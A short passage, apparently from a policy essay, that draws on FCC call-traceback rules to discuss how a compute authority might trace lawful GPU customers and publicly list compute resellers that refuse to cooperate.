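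Training a large model is also normally legal, so a compute authority would mostly be tracing lawful customers. Under the FCC's rules, the telephone industry's tracing consortium must be a neutral third party and certify that it will focus on fraudulent, abusive or unlawful calls. Lawful compute customers have a stronger claim to confidentiality, and the authority would need a law that let it request information without first suspecting an offence.

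A milder measure than cutting off uncooperative resellers would be to publish their names. The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) describes an annual report to Congress that must list every provider that refused to take part in traces, with any reason it gave. A similar list of compute resellers would cost little to produce, and a chip owner could consult it before renting out 10,000 GPUs.
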